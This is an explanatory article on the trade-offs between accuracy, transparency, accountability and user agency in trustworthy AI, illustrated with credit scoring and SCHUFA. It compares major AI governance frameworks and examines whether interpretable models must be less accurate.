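# Trustworthy AI: the trade-offs between accuracy, transparency, accountability and user agency

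## What do accuracy, transparency, accountability and user agency mean?

Trustworthy AI usually refers to artificial intelligence systems that people have good reason to rely on. Researchers, companies and governments have drawn up many lists of requirements for such systems, and four recur under varying names: accuracy (the system should predict well), transparency (people should be able to find out how it works), accountability (someone should have to answer for it) and user agency (the people who use it or are affected by its results should keep some control).

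A bank's loan model involves all four. The model uses facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and missed payments, to estimate the chance that they will default, or fail to repay. The bank grants the loan if the estimate is low enough. Bad estimates lose the bank money and deny loans to reliable applicants, so accuracy matters to both. An applicant who is refused will ask why, which is a matter of transparency. The bank is accountable to supervisors and courts, which may ask it to justify the way it lends and may penalise it. User agency would let the loan officer overrule the model, and let the applicant correct a wrong entry and ask for a second look.

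In Germany, for example, the credit bureau SCHUFA sells scores to banks and shops and holds data on more than 68 million people. In March 2026 it announced a new score based on twelve criteria instead of roughly 100 (Hesse, 2026, *Neuer Schufa-Score*). The points for each criterion add up to a total between 100 and 999, and according to SCHUFA, the applicant and the bank see the same score for the first time. The bank still combines that score with other data before it decides.

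### Predictive performance

"Accuracy" is used loosely to mean predictive performance, which is a broader term. Predictive performance is how often a system's outputs are right, and how close they come, on cases outside its training data. It can be measured in several ways, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

The simplest measure of accuracy is the error rate, the share of cases the model gets wrong. It is a poor guide when the outcome is rare. If 3 borrowers in 100 default, a model that approves everybody is wrong only 3% of the time but is useless to the bank.

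Lenders care more about ranking. The order of applicants by risk determines their rating class, and the rating class drives interest rates and fees, as *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) explains. The standard measure of ranking is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". To compute it, take every possible pair of one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid. Let C be the number of pairs in which the model gave the defaulter the higher risk, D the number in which it gave the defaulter the lower risk, and T the number of ties. Then

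AUC = (C + ½T) / (C + D + T).

A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a model with no ranking power scores 0.5. Suppose a model assigns risks of 0.40 and 0.20 to two borrowers who later default, and 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 to three who repay. The model gives the defaulter the higher risk in five of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Doubling all five risks would leave their order and the AUC unchanged, but the two sets of numbers cannot both be correct as probabilities. Correct probabilities require calibration, which *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026) describes as follows: among cases to which a model assigns a risk of 0.30, about 30% should turn out to have the event. A bank that sets interest rates from badly calibrated risks will overcharge or undercharge whole groups of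 customers even if it has ranked them perfectly. In medicine, a model may likewise put patients in the right order and still overestimate everyone's chance of disease. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review in which 63% of models were reported with a measure of ranking but only 36% with a measure of calibration.

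Poor ranking is a more serious flaw than poor calibration, because only calibration can be fixed afterwards. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026), a comparison of classifiers, points out that a later correction can stretch or shrink a model's probabilities until they match observed frequencies. The correction does not change the AUC as long as it preserves the order of cases. In the same comparison, the support vector machine, an older type of classifier, came second on a measure of calibration but was among the models ranked 15th to 17th on AUC.

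A lender must also choose the cutoff between approval and refusal, which determines two more measurements. Recall is the share of actual defaulters whom the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged applicants who really would default. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3, a large neural network pretrained on many tables of data, did best in its tests on every ranking measure. XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, had the highest recall because it flagged more people, but this lowered its precision. A bank that flags more people makes fewer bad loans but also refuses more applicants who would have paid.

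Language models also need to be measured for consistency, because they may answer the same question differently on a second try, while a scorecard returns the same score for the same file every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants, and the researchers ran each question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers estimated that these models would get all of 16 tries right, four on each variant in a family, 86% of the time on average (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Four correct answers in a row to the same question were much more common (93.8% to 97.5%), so most of the drop came from having to get every variant right.

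Small differences between models on a single try became large when every try had to succeed. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the first measure and 29.4 points behind on the second. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already failed, so their figures are not failure rates for ordinary use. The gap between the two measures should still concern a bank that uses a language model to read payslips, because two applicants with almost identical documents could get different results.

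### Transparency, interpretable models and explanations

Transparency means that information is available about a system's data, design and test results, where it is used, and why it produces particular outputs. Much of this information does not explain how the system works internally. A bank could publish its data sources and every test result even if nobody, including its own staff, could follow how the model turns an application into a number.

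An interpretable model is one whose workings a person can follow directly. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) gives shallow decision trees and linear models (weighted sums of the inputs) as examples, and deep neural networks as the opposite case. A scorecard with twelve lines of points is also interpretable. Whether interpretable models must predict less accurately is much disputed.

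A model can be a black box, the opposite of an interpretable model, because it is too complex to follow even with full access or because its owner keeps it secret. SCHUFA's mortgage score may be a German example of the second kind. *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (IT Finanzmagazin, 2026), citing research by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, reports that banks can buy this separate score, which uses different criteria and weights, and that business customers can draw on extra data from a pool of up to 40 features. The mortgage score may be as simple as the public one, but it is still a black box to an applicant who cannot see its formula. According to Hesse's summary, SCHUFA replied that it never promised to offer only one score. IT Finanzmagazin accepts that banks need finer tools, since a €500,000 mortgage and a €5,000 consumer loan carry different risks, and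 objects only to the lack of openness.

An applicant with SCHUFA's table of points can recompute the total, but the table alone does not show how SCHUFA arrived at the weights or how well the total predicts default. Learning these facts about the system requires documents and test results.

When a model is too complex to follow, its owner can use a separate method to explain an output after the model has produced it. This is called a post-hoc explanation. One of the best-known methods is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). To explain the output for a single loan application, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model's output for similar applications. The weights are the explanation. They might show, for example, that missed payments counted heavily against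 the applicant and that income counted slightly in their favour.

However, the weights describe the imitation, which can differ from the model. Cresswell reviews research in which explanations matched the model's behaviour more closely for some groups of people than for others. Explanations can also fail to reveal that a model relies on a sensitive attribute such as race or sex, and so hide discrimination. An interpretable model cannot differ from its explanation, because they are the same thing.

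Applicants often get far less than this. vzbv (2025), the federation of German consumer organisations, surveyed people who had recently been refused credit or payment by instalments, a group it estimated at about 900,000 adults nationwide. Forty percent said they were given no reason, and another 24% said they were given one but could not understand it. An interpretable model would not by itself help the first group, because lenders would still have to tell them the reason.

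### Accountability

Accountability is a relation in which an identifiable person or organisation must explain and justify its conduct to a body that can question it, judge its answers and impose consequences. Calling a loan system accountable therefore means little unless we know who must answer for it, to whom, and what consequences they could face.

The literature on trustworthy AI often defines accountability more loosely. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024), a review of 183 publications, describes it as understanding who is responsible for a system's decisions and having ways to intervene against harmful results. Cresswell includes legal recourse for the people a system harms. Naming a responsible person is the easiest of these elements to supply and the least useful on its own. A bank can put a head of lending in charge of its model, but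 the appointment changes nothing if no one ever questions that person.

The bank, unlike the model, has a licence to lose and money to pay a fine, so it can be held accountable. In Germany a bank can generally switch to the new score only after notifying its supervisor and obtaining approval, according to SCHUFA's *are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*. The bureau is also accountable, but to a different body. In October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set aside earlier judgments on how fully SCHUFA must explain its scoring, and a court in Dresden must now hear the four cases again, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported. A single loan refusal can thus involve two organisations and several bodies that may call them to account, and an applicant may not know which of them to approach.

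### User agency

User agency is people's power to direct, override, refuse or contest what a system does. The word "user" can cover three roles. The operator works with the system's output, as the loan officer does in the loan case. The end user uses a product for their own purposes, like a customer who asks the bank's online assistant a question. The decision subject is the person the decision is about, here the applicant, who may never use the system. These roles can overlap. For example, an applicant who fills in the bank's web form is an end user of the form and the subject of the decision that follows.

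Control means something different in each role. For a loan officer, it means being free to depart from the model's recommendation; for an end user, being able to steer the tool or switch it off; and for an applicant, being able to correct the data, object, and have a person reconsider the decision. More control for one can mean less for another. For example, a bank that lets officers reject applicants whom the model would have approved gives officers more power without giving applicants any.

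Kowald and colleagues make a related distinction between human agency, the broad idea that people should control the important parts of their lives, and human oversight, the narrower idea that people should supervise a system. They grade oversight by how closely people are involved. With a human "in the loop", a person can step into each decision. With a human "on the loop", a person mainly monitors the system and intervenes when something goes wrong. With a human "out of the loop", nobody intervenes. These grades describe only the operator's involvement, so an applicant whose case is handled with a bank officer in the loop may have no more say than one at a fully automatic bank.

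A model can also affect user agency through the behaviour it rewards or penalises. PwC Legal's *Financial Services* recounts concerns that, under the old SCHUFA method, people damaged their own scores by asking several lenders for offers. The new method treats all enquiries within 28 days as one. This gives applicants more freedom to shop around without requiring an added user control or a right of appeal.

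### Trade-offs

A trade-off exists when no available option improves one property without worsening another. Suppose a bank has three loan models and, for simplicity, judges each by its accuracy and the number of rules a person must read to follow how it works.

| Model | Accuracy | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 200 |
| B | 89% | 12 |
| C | 86% | 20 |

A bank that switches from C to B gains three points of accuracy and has eight fewer rules. Choosing between A and B involves a real trade-off, because A is one point more accurate but has 188 more rules. A and B form the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which no available alternative is better on one property and at least as good on the rest. C is not on the frontier, so a bank could not justify its lower accuracy as necessary for transparency.

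The frontier depends on which models people have built so far. If a researcher found a model D with 90% accuracy and 12 rules, D would beat both A and B, and the trade-off would be gone. The frontier also depends on measurement. On a test of 1,000 loans, an accuracy figure near 90% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so A's lead over B could disappear in a second test. The number of rules is only an indirect measure of how well people understand a model.

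Real properties can behave in the same mixed way. Some lenders impose common-sense constraints on their models, such as requiring that more missed payments never lower the estimated risk. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) examined such constraints on several credit datasets and found no consistent trade-off between ranking and calibration. Cresswell, by contrast, found documented conflicts between every pair of properties among fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty measurement. For example, a common technique that protects privacy by adding noise during training tends to reduce accuracy most for groups with little data. Cresswell deliberately looked for conflicts and set positive interactions aside, so although the survey is good evidence that conflicts are common, it is weak evidence that they are unavoidable.

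### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the attitude of a person who relies on a system and expects it to do its job. A system is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. Trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other. For example, a plausible explanation that hides a model's use of a sensitive attribute raises trust in the model without making it trustworthy.

Trust can fall when a system becomes more open. After Germany's new credit score was introduced, people complained to consumer advice centres that their ratings had dropped from "excellent" to "good" or lower although their finances hadn't changed. One person quoted by vzbv (2026) called the drop neither transparent nor justified. These complaints are evidence about trust, but finding out whether the new score predicts default better or worse than the old one would require comparing both with later repayments.

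Some philosophers hold that people can rely on software, as they rely on a bridge, but cannot trust it. On their view, calling a loan model "trustworthy" is shorthand for saying that the bank, credit bureau and supervisor behind it are trustworthy. Others call a system itself trustworthy if it is reliable, fair and transparent and respects people's autonomy. The disagreement matters in practice because predictive performance can be a property of the model alone, while accountability always requires people or institutions that can answer for the model.

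## How do definitions of trustworthy AI balance these properties?

There is no standard definition of trustworthy AI, but five well-known texts show the range of definitions. They identify broadly the same properties as important, but give much less guidance on how much of one property a system may lose to gain another.

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) were written by its High-Level Expert Group on AI, with members from universities, companies and campaign groups. The guidelines state that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements. Three of them are transparency, accountability, and human agency together with oversight. The other four cover robustness and safety, privacy and the handling of data, fairness and diversity, and the well-being of society and the environment.

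The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) followed a month later. The OECD has 38 mostly wealthy member countries, and its recommendations are politically but not legally binding. This one sets out five principles: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The G20 group of large economies drew its own AI principles from this text.

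The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. One chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The first, "valid and reliable", means that the system does its intended job correctly and consistently. The others are safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness.

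The other two texts come from researchers. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) began with six properties that computer scientists already wanted from ordinary software, such as reliability, security and usability. She added accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability and ethical use, and left the list open for others "yet to be identified". Kowald and colleagues condensed earlier frameworks into six requirements, treating well-being and sustainability as a foundation for the six rather than as separate requirements.

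### Where the four properties appear

| Definition | Accuracy | Transparency | Accountability | User agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Part of robustness and safety | Separate requirement | Separate requirement | Separate requirement, with oversight |
| OECD | Not named | Separate principle, with explainability | Separate principle | Spread over three principles |
| NIST | Part of "valid and reliable" | Paired with accountability | Paired with transparency | Not a separate characteristic |
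| Wing | Separate property | Separate property | Separate property | Missing; usability comes closest |
| Kowald and colleagues | Paired with robustness | Paired with explainability | Separate requirement | Separate requirement, with oversight |

The OECD does not mention accuracy in its principles. It asks that systems "function appropriately" and that the people behind them answer for their proper functioning. A loan model that ran without faults but ranked applicants poorly might satisfy that wording. NIST is much stricter and asks for accuracy to be measured on realistic test cases that represent expected conditions of use, with attention to false alarms, missed cases and how well people and the system perform together. A bank that tested its model only on past customers would fall short if it planned to lend to a different group.

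The definitions differ most in how they treat user agency. NIST covers parts of it under other headings: the ability to shut a system down under safety, redress for wrong outputs under transparency, and consent to the use of personal data under privacy. A bank could therefore assess all seven characteristics without considering how much say its applicants have overall. The closest property in Wing's definition is usability, meaning that a person can use the system easily. A loan officer may find the software easy to use and still have no power to overrule it.

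The OECD places "human agency and oversight" under human rights, and the information people need to challenge an output under transparency. In 2024 it added that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm. Kowald and colleagues treat agency as a separate requirement, but they found little research on it. Of their 183 publications, 20 concern agency and oversight, compared with 47 on transparency. They say agency is probably the hardest of these properties to verify. They suggest that an evaluator could look for signs of it in a system's design, or at least identify where a system clearly restricts it.

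Definitions that use the same word may require different things. For accountability, Wing asks "who or what is responsible" for an outcome, which a bank could answer with a name. The European Commission also expects audits of data, algorithms and design, as well as accessible redress for people the system harms. The OECD asks organisations to keep records of data, processes and decisions so that they can respond to inquiries.

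The term "interpretable" causes more confusion. NIST defines transparency as covering what happened in a system, explainability as covering how it reached a decision, and interpretability as covering why it did so and what the output means to the user. NIST suggests that describing why the system made a prediction can often reduce the risk of poor interpretability. By that standard, a bank could make a large neural network interpretable if it attached a good explanation to each refusal. Most researchers who study the link between accuracy and interpretability would still call that network a black box, because the explanation is post-hoc.

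### Revisions since 2019

The Expert Group's requirements have not changed. The European Commission lists nothing newer than a self-assessment checklist from July 2020, which turns the seven requirements into questions for developers. The OECD revised its principles in 2023 to update the definition of an AI system, and again in May 2024, when it added material on misuse, misinformation and environmental sustainability. The 2024 revision also moved risk management and record-keeping into the accountability principle.

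NIST is rewriting its framework. The online edition of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) carries a notice that the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of those is among the four properties, but the instruction could change how the agency treats fairness. In April 2026, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlined a version of the framework for critical infrastructure, including industrial control systems. In December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's current term for AI in general. The 2023 characteristics remain the agency's adopted definition while the new text is a draft.

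### What the authors say about conflicts

The Expert Group accepted that its requirements can conflict, giving the example of a system that becomes more explainable but less accurate, or the reverse. It wanted such trade-offs "explicitly acknowledged" and judged by the risk they pose to ethical principles and fundamental rights. Whoever makes the choice must give reasons, document them, review the decision later and be accountable for it. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system "should not proceed in that form". The group also held that some rights, such as human dignity, can never be balanced against anything.

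These rules are part of the accountability requirement, so others rely on accountability to check how a bank trades off the seven requirements. But accountability is one of the seven, and a bank might be tempted to give up some of it for a better model. Doing so would make that decision harder for others to check.

The group built one trade-off into its requirements: the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. A bank that fully automates small loans could compensate for having no loan officer by testing the system more thoroughly. That may protect applicants from errors, but they would still have no one to talk to.

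NIST lists possible conflicts "between predictive accuracy and interpretability", between interpretability and privacy, and between privacy and accuracy. It says that analysing a trade-off can show how large it is, but that such analyses "do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff". The answer depends on the values at stake in each setting, and organisations should reach it in a transparent and justifiable way. NIST considers a system undesirable if it is accurate but opaque, or if it is secure, private and transparent but inaccurate.

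The OECD describes its principles as complementary and wants people to consider them "as a whole". It has no rule for conflicts between them, but its qualifying phrases partly serve as one. Organisations should explain the factors behind a decision in plain language "where feasible and useful", and should meet several other duties in ways appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art. A bank with a very complex model could argue that a plain explanation is not feasible and claim to have met the OECD principle in full, whereas the Expert Group's rules would require it to record that as a trade-off and defend it.

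Wing observes that machine learning researchers treat accuracy as the "gold standard", and argues that trustworthy AI requires them to explore trade-offs with the other properties. People might, for instance, accept a somewhat less accurate model because it is fairer. Her main proposal, though, is to prove that a model has a desired property. She writes the task as

D, M ⊨ P,

which means that, given stated assumptions about the data D, the model M satisfies the property P. In the loan case, P might be the rule that an extra missed payment never lowers an applicant's estimated risk. A proof would cover every application that fits the assumptions, including those that nobody has tested.

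Formal proof suits some properties better than others. Wing notes that researchers have not yet formalised transparency and may never do so. Accountability looks at least as hard to formalise, because it depends on what supervisors, courts and managers do after the model produces its output. A bank that relied heavily on proofs could have strong guarantees about the model but none about the organisation using it.

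Kowald and colleagues discuss conflicts one requirement at a time. They report that every main type of technique for making a model fairer can reduce its accuracy, and that no standard exists for how much accuracy to give up. They also cite research that traces this conflict to historical bias in the data. If that research is right, a corrected model can look less accurate partly because its accuracy is measured against unfair records.

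### Four ways to combine the properties

A definition that lists several properties also needs a rule for combining them. The five texts suggest four such rules, which can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same model is trustworthy.

Under a checklist, a system must meet every requirement, and exceeding one makes no difference. With minimum levels, a system must reach the minimum on each property, and beyond that the designers may favour whichever property they like. A weighted balance adds up weighted scores for the properties, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A strict priority ranks the properties, and a lower-ranked one counts only when systems tie on everything above it.

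Suppose a bank scores three loan models from 0 to 10 on each property. The first is a scorecard, a short table of points. The second, built in-house, combines thousands of decision trees, and named staff must justify its results to the board. The third, from an outside vendor, predicts best and makes corrections and reviews easy for applicants, but the vendor refuses audits and nobody at the bank can defend the model's results. The scores are invented.

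| Model | Accuracy | Transparency | Accountability | User agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | 7 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| In-house model | 9 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Vendor model | 10 | 5 | 2 | 8 |

If the bank uses a checklist that counts a requirement as met at 6 points or more, only the scorecard passes. The in-house model fails on transparency, and the vendor model fails on transparency and accountability.

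The bank could also set a minimum score of 4 for every property and choose the most accurate model that meets it. It would then choose the in-house model. The vendor model would still fail because it scores 2 for accountability. This result depends on the minimum chosen, because a minimum of 6 would exclude the same two models as the checklist.

For a weighted balance, the bank might give accuracy a weight of 0.7 and each of the other properties 0.1, and require a total of at least 8. The vendor model gets

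0.7 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 8.5.

The in-house model also passes, with 8.3. The scorecard, which was the only model to pass the checklist, gets 7.4 and is now the only one that fails. With equal weights of 0.25, only the scorecard passes, with exactly 8, while the in-house model falls to 7.25 and the vendor model to 6.25.

Under a strict priority, the choice is just as sensitive to the order of the properties. If accuracy comes first, the bank buys the vendor model, and would do so even if that model were only a hundredth of a point more accurate. If accountability comes first, the scorecard and the in-house model tie at 8, and the bank chooses the in-house model if accuracy comes second.

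None of the five texts follows one of these rules throughout. The European Commission presents the seven requirements as a checklist that a system should meet to count as trustworthy. But the Expert Group's passage on trade-offs makes sense only with minimum levels, since the group accepts some loss of a property but rules out going ahead when the loss is too great. Of the five texts, its treatment of human dignity comes closest to a strict priority. Kowald and colleagues also write of requirements that systems must fulfil. The OECD's list is a checklist too, although its qualifying phrases make several items easy to satisfy. Wing is willing to trade some accuracy for fairness, which fits a weighted balance, but she proposes no weights.

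NIST combines the most approaches to balancing these properties, so an organisation could cite it for almost any of the verdicts above. It calls "valid and reliable" a necessary condition of trustworthiness, which sets a minimum level for accuracy. It recommends balancing the characteristics according to the context of use, and says some may not apply. It also says trustworthiness "is only as strong as its weakest characteristics". A bank that took this literally would judge each loan model by its lowest score, giving the scorecard 7, the in-house model 5 and the vendor model 2, whatever weights the bank preferred.

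### Objections to these definitions

Balancing can let a high accuracy score offset a failure of accountability. In the example with a weight of 0.7, one extra point of accuracy makes up for seven lost points of accountability, so the vendor model ranked first even though nobody could answer for it. A lower weight on accuracy would reduce this effect but not remove it, because in any weighted sum a gain in one property can offset a loss in another. The scores are also unreliable. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* points out that fairness, accountability and transparency are hard to measure and open to differing interpretations. A bank can count its model's errors, but a score of 8 for accountability is mostly a judgement, which a manager can adjust to favour a particular model.

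Defenders of balancing can reply that a bank should first set minimum levels and then use weights only to choose among the models that meet them. This answers the objection for the vendor model, but it creates a new problem when no model meets every minimum. The Expert Group's answer is to stop, but a bank that rejects all three models will still make loans, perhaps on the judgement of individual officers, whose decisions could be less accurate and no easier to explain. Minimum levels therefore protect applicants only if the bank also applies them to whatever replaces the model.

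*The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) argues that principles such as fairness are so general that people with very different interests can all endorse them, but that this generality also makes them little help in hard cases. A list of such principles hides disagreements that return when someone has to build a system. The paper recommends that researchers and policymakers start with specific tensions, such as the one between more accurate decisions and fair and equal treatment. AlgorithmWatch's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework* similarly argues that removing all bias is not a feasible goal because definitions of fairness conflict with one another. It says policy should consist of reasoned and publicly legitimate choices about which biases to accept.

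This complaint applies most to the OECD's text, which does not discuss conflicts. It applies less to the Expert Group and NIST, which both name specific conflicts and say how an organisation should settle them, but not what the answer should be. That restraint is defensible because a loan model and a cancer test may call for different answers, and dozens of governments would probably never have agreed on a ranking. A list also helps a bank remember properties it might otherwise forget. Still, two banks could follow the same guidelines carefully, document everything and reach opposite decisions about the in-house model.

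Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, argued that the EU has merged trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sorts systems by risk and treats those whose remaining risks are acceptable as fit to be trusted. But companies and experts do most of the risk assessment, whereas citizens give or withhold trust, partly because of their experience with the institution using the system. An expert might accept a loan model's 5% rate of wrongful refusals because the model benefits borrowers as a whole. An applicant who is wrongly refused, and who had no part in that judgement, gains no reason from it to trust the bank.

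ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, raised a similar worry about narrowing in its *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024). The EU had consulted the public on a code for "trustworthy" general-purpose AI, but the first draft dropped the word and referred only to EU law. ALLAI objected that the AI Act deals with only the lawful part of the Expert Group's definition and leaves out the ethical and robust parts. But the Act also includes duties on accuracy, robustness and human oversight for high-risk systems, so the division is less clear than ALLAI suggests.

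The EU's defenders can reply to Laux and his co-authors that a law needs a test companies can apply before they sell a system, and that public trust would make a poor test because it can diverge from how well the system works. This supports using acceptable risk as a legal standard, but it is not a reason to call a system that meets the standard trustworthy. It also doesn't answer the critics' point about who decides which risks are acceptable.

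Bryson (2018), in *No One Should Trust AI*, rejected the term. She argued that trust is a relationship between peers, in which one party relies on another's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do, and that software is not a peer and makes no promises. In her view, people also don't need to trust software, because engineers can build systems so that others can check their reliability and hold the people responsible to account when the systems cause damage. Talk of trustworthy AI could even help those people avoid responsibility, for example if it led an applicant refused by a bank to blame the model instead of the bank.

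One reply is that the word "trustworthy" does little harm as long as everyone knows what it covers. NIST describes its characteristics of trustworthy AI as attributes of socio-technical systems, meaning the software together with the people and organisations around it. On that reading, the term already covers both the software and a bank that uses it.

If Bryson is right that only people and institutions can deserve trust, a bank should not be free to trade away accountability for better predictions, because without accountability nobody is answerable for the claim that the model is accurate or transparent. This supports a firm minimum level of accountability, but not strict priority over the other properties. Under strict priority, the bank would have to choose a slightly more accountable model even if its predictions were useless, and even a fully accountable bank would then refuse the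 wrong people.

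## Must an interpretable model be less accurate?

The Expert Group and NIST both say that accuracy and interpretability can conflict. Breiman (2001), a statistician who invented several widely used prediction methods, had already described this conflict in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. He wrote that most statisticians assume a formula for how their data arose and then fit it. A minority, which he put at 2%, treat that process as unknown and judge a model by how well it predicts. Breiman had joined this minority, but he thought its models had to be complicated to be accurate. He called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy "Occam", after the principle that simpler explanations are better.

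Breiman's evidence, which Rudin (2025) collects in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, came from the methods of his day. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction, and he noted that linear regression usually predicts less well than neural networks. His own random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, predicted better than single trees, but he accepted that no doctor could read fifty trees hooked together.

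Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), published a comment objecting to Breiman's argument. On one credit dataset, his large scorecard had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's scorecard was an exception.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, later drew the conflict as a chart for its explainable AI programme. Deep learning has the highest performance and the lowest explainability on the chart, decision trees have the reverse, and other methods fall in between. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objected in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that the chart had no data behind it and no units on its axes. She also thought it unfair to compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 and blame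 interpretability for the difference. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy reproduced the chart in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) and complained that discussion of the trade-off was often informal and full of misconceptions.

### Three claims that people confuse

The claim that interpretable models are less accurate may mean that no accurate interpretable model exists for the problem, that one exists but is too hard to find, or only that the usual simple methods do worse than the usual complex ones. A bank with an inaccurate scorecard should respond differently in each case. If no accurate scorecard exists, the bank must choose between accuracy and interpretability. If one exists but is hard to find, the bank needs more computing time. If its method is at fault, it needs a better method.

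*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) reserves the term "trade-off" for cases in which no accurate model is interpretable. Breiman's comparisons cannot establish that. His tree algorithm, CART, chooses one split at a time by a rule of thumb and then prunes the result. It does not search for the best tree overall, so, as Rudin points out, a poor tree from CART does not show that no good tree exists. Linear models are also a restrictive kind of simple model. For example, they force risk to rise or fall steadily with age, whereas the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. A generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one separately plotted curve per input, can follow that shape and still fit on a sheet of paper.

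Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give an example from lending in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*. FICO released a dataset for a competition in explaining black boxes, and the organisers thought no accurate interpretable model of it existed. Seven types of model reached test accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%, and the best was an interpretable additive model. A decision tree with only seven end points reached about 72%, and a program that searches for the best small tree found it in 8.1 seconds. The accuracies varied by about two percentage points between test samples, so the results rule out a large loss of accuracy from using the tree on this dataset, but not a small one.

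### What a smaller class of models gains and loses

Let F be all the models a bank would consider, and let S be those its staff can follow. Write R(f) for the error rate of a model f on new cases, and R\*(F) and R\*(S) for the lowest error rates in the two classes. Every model in S is also in F, so

R\*(F) ≤ R\*(S).

The best interpretable model can be at most as accurate as the best model overall, because interpretable models are a subset of all models. The gap may be zero, and the same limit applies to any subset, so this argument does not show that interpretability itself reduces accuracy.

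Besides, the bank doesn't know which model is best. It can only pick the one that made the fewest errors on past loans, and some of that success will be luck. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore split the error of a learned model into two parts. If f̂ is the model that the bank learns from class S, then

R(f̂) = R\*(S) + [R(f̂) − R\*(S)].

The term R\*(S) is the approximation error, the error of the best model in the class. The bracketed term is the estimation error, the extra error from choosing a model with limited data. A larger class can only lower the approximation error, but it tends to raise the estimation error because it contains more bad models that could fit past loans well by chance.

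For a learner that picks the model with the fewest training errors, a standard bound on the estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/m). Here m is the number of training cases and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class is: the size of the largest set of cases that its models can label in every possible way. Under this rule, 100 times as much data cuts the estimation error to a tenth. The following figures are hypothetical:

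| Past loans | Class | Approximation error | Estimation error | Error on new loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | All models | 10% | 6 points | 16% |
| 500 | Interpretable models | 12% | 1 point | 13% |
| 50,000 | All models | 10% | 0.6 points | 10.6% |
| 50,000 | Interpretable models | 12% | 0.1 points | 12.1% |

Restricting the bank to interpretable models makes its predictions three points better with 500 loans but 1.5 points worse with 50,000. The two classes tie at 3,125 loans, where both have an error of 12.4%. A small lender and a large one could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about which class is more accurate.

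The bound may overstate the larger class's disadvantage, because it concerns the worst model in a class and a particular learned model may do much better. In practice, complex methods also have settings that limit their complexity. And if the larger class contains a nearly perfect model, the class's estimation error can shrink like d/m instead of √(d/m), so four times the data cuts the error to a quarter instead of a half. A class can contain such a model only when the inputs almost determine the outcome.

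Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability is possible. They treat interpretability as a yes-or-no property and assume that nobody uses the training data to decide which models count as interpretable. They do not have to define interpretability, but without a definition they cannot show how large the gap between 10% and 12% would be for a real bank.

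### Why many good models may include a simple one

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, proposed a way to tell whether that gap is likely to be small before anyone has found a good simple model. They started from Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect after Kurosawa's film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. In the FICO example, the boosted trees and the additive model had similar accuracy, but scrambling applicants' external risk estimates raised the loss of the trees by 18% and that of the additive model by only 1%.

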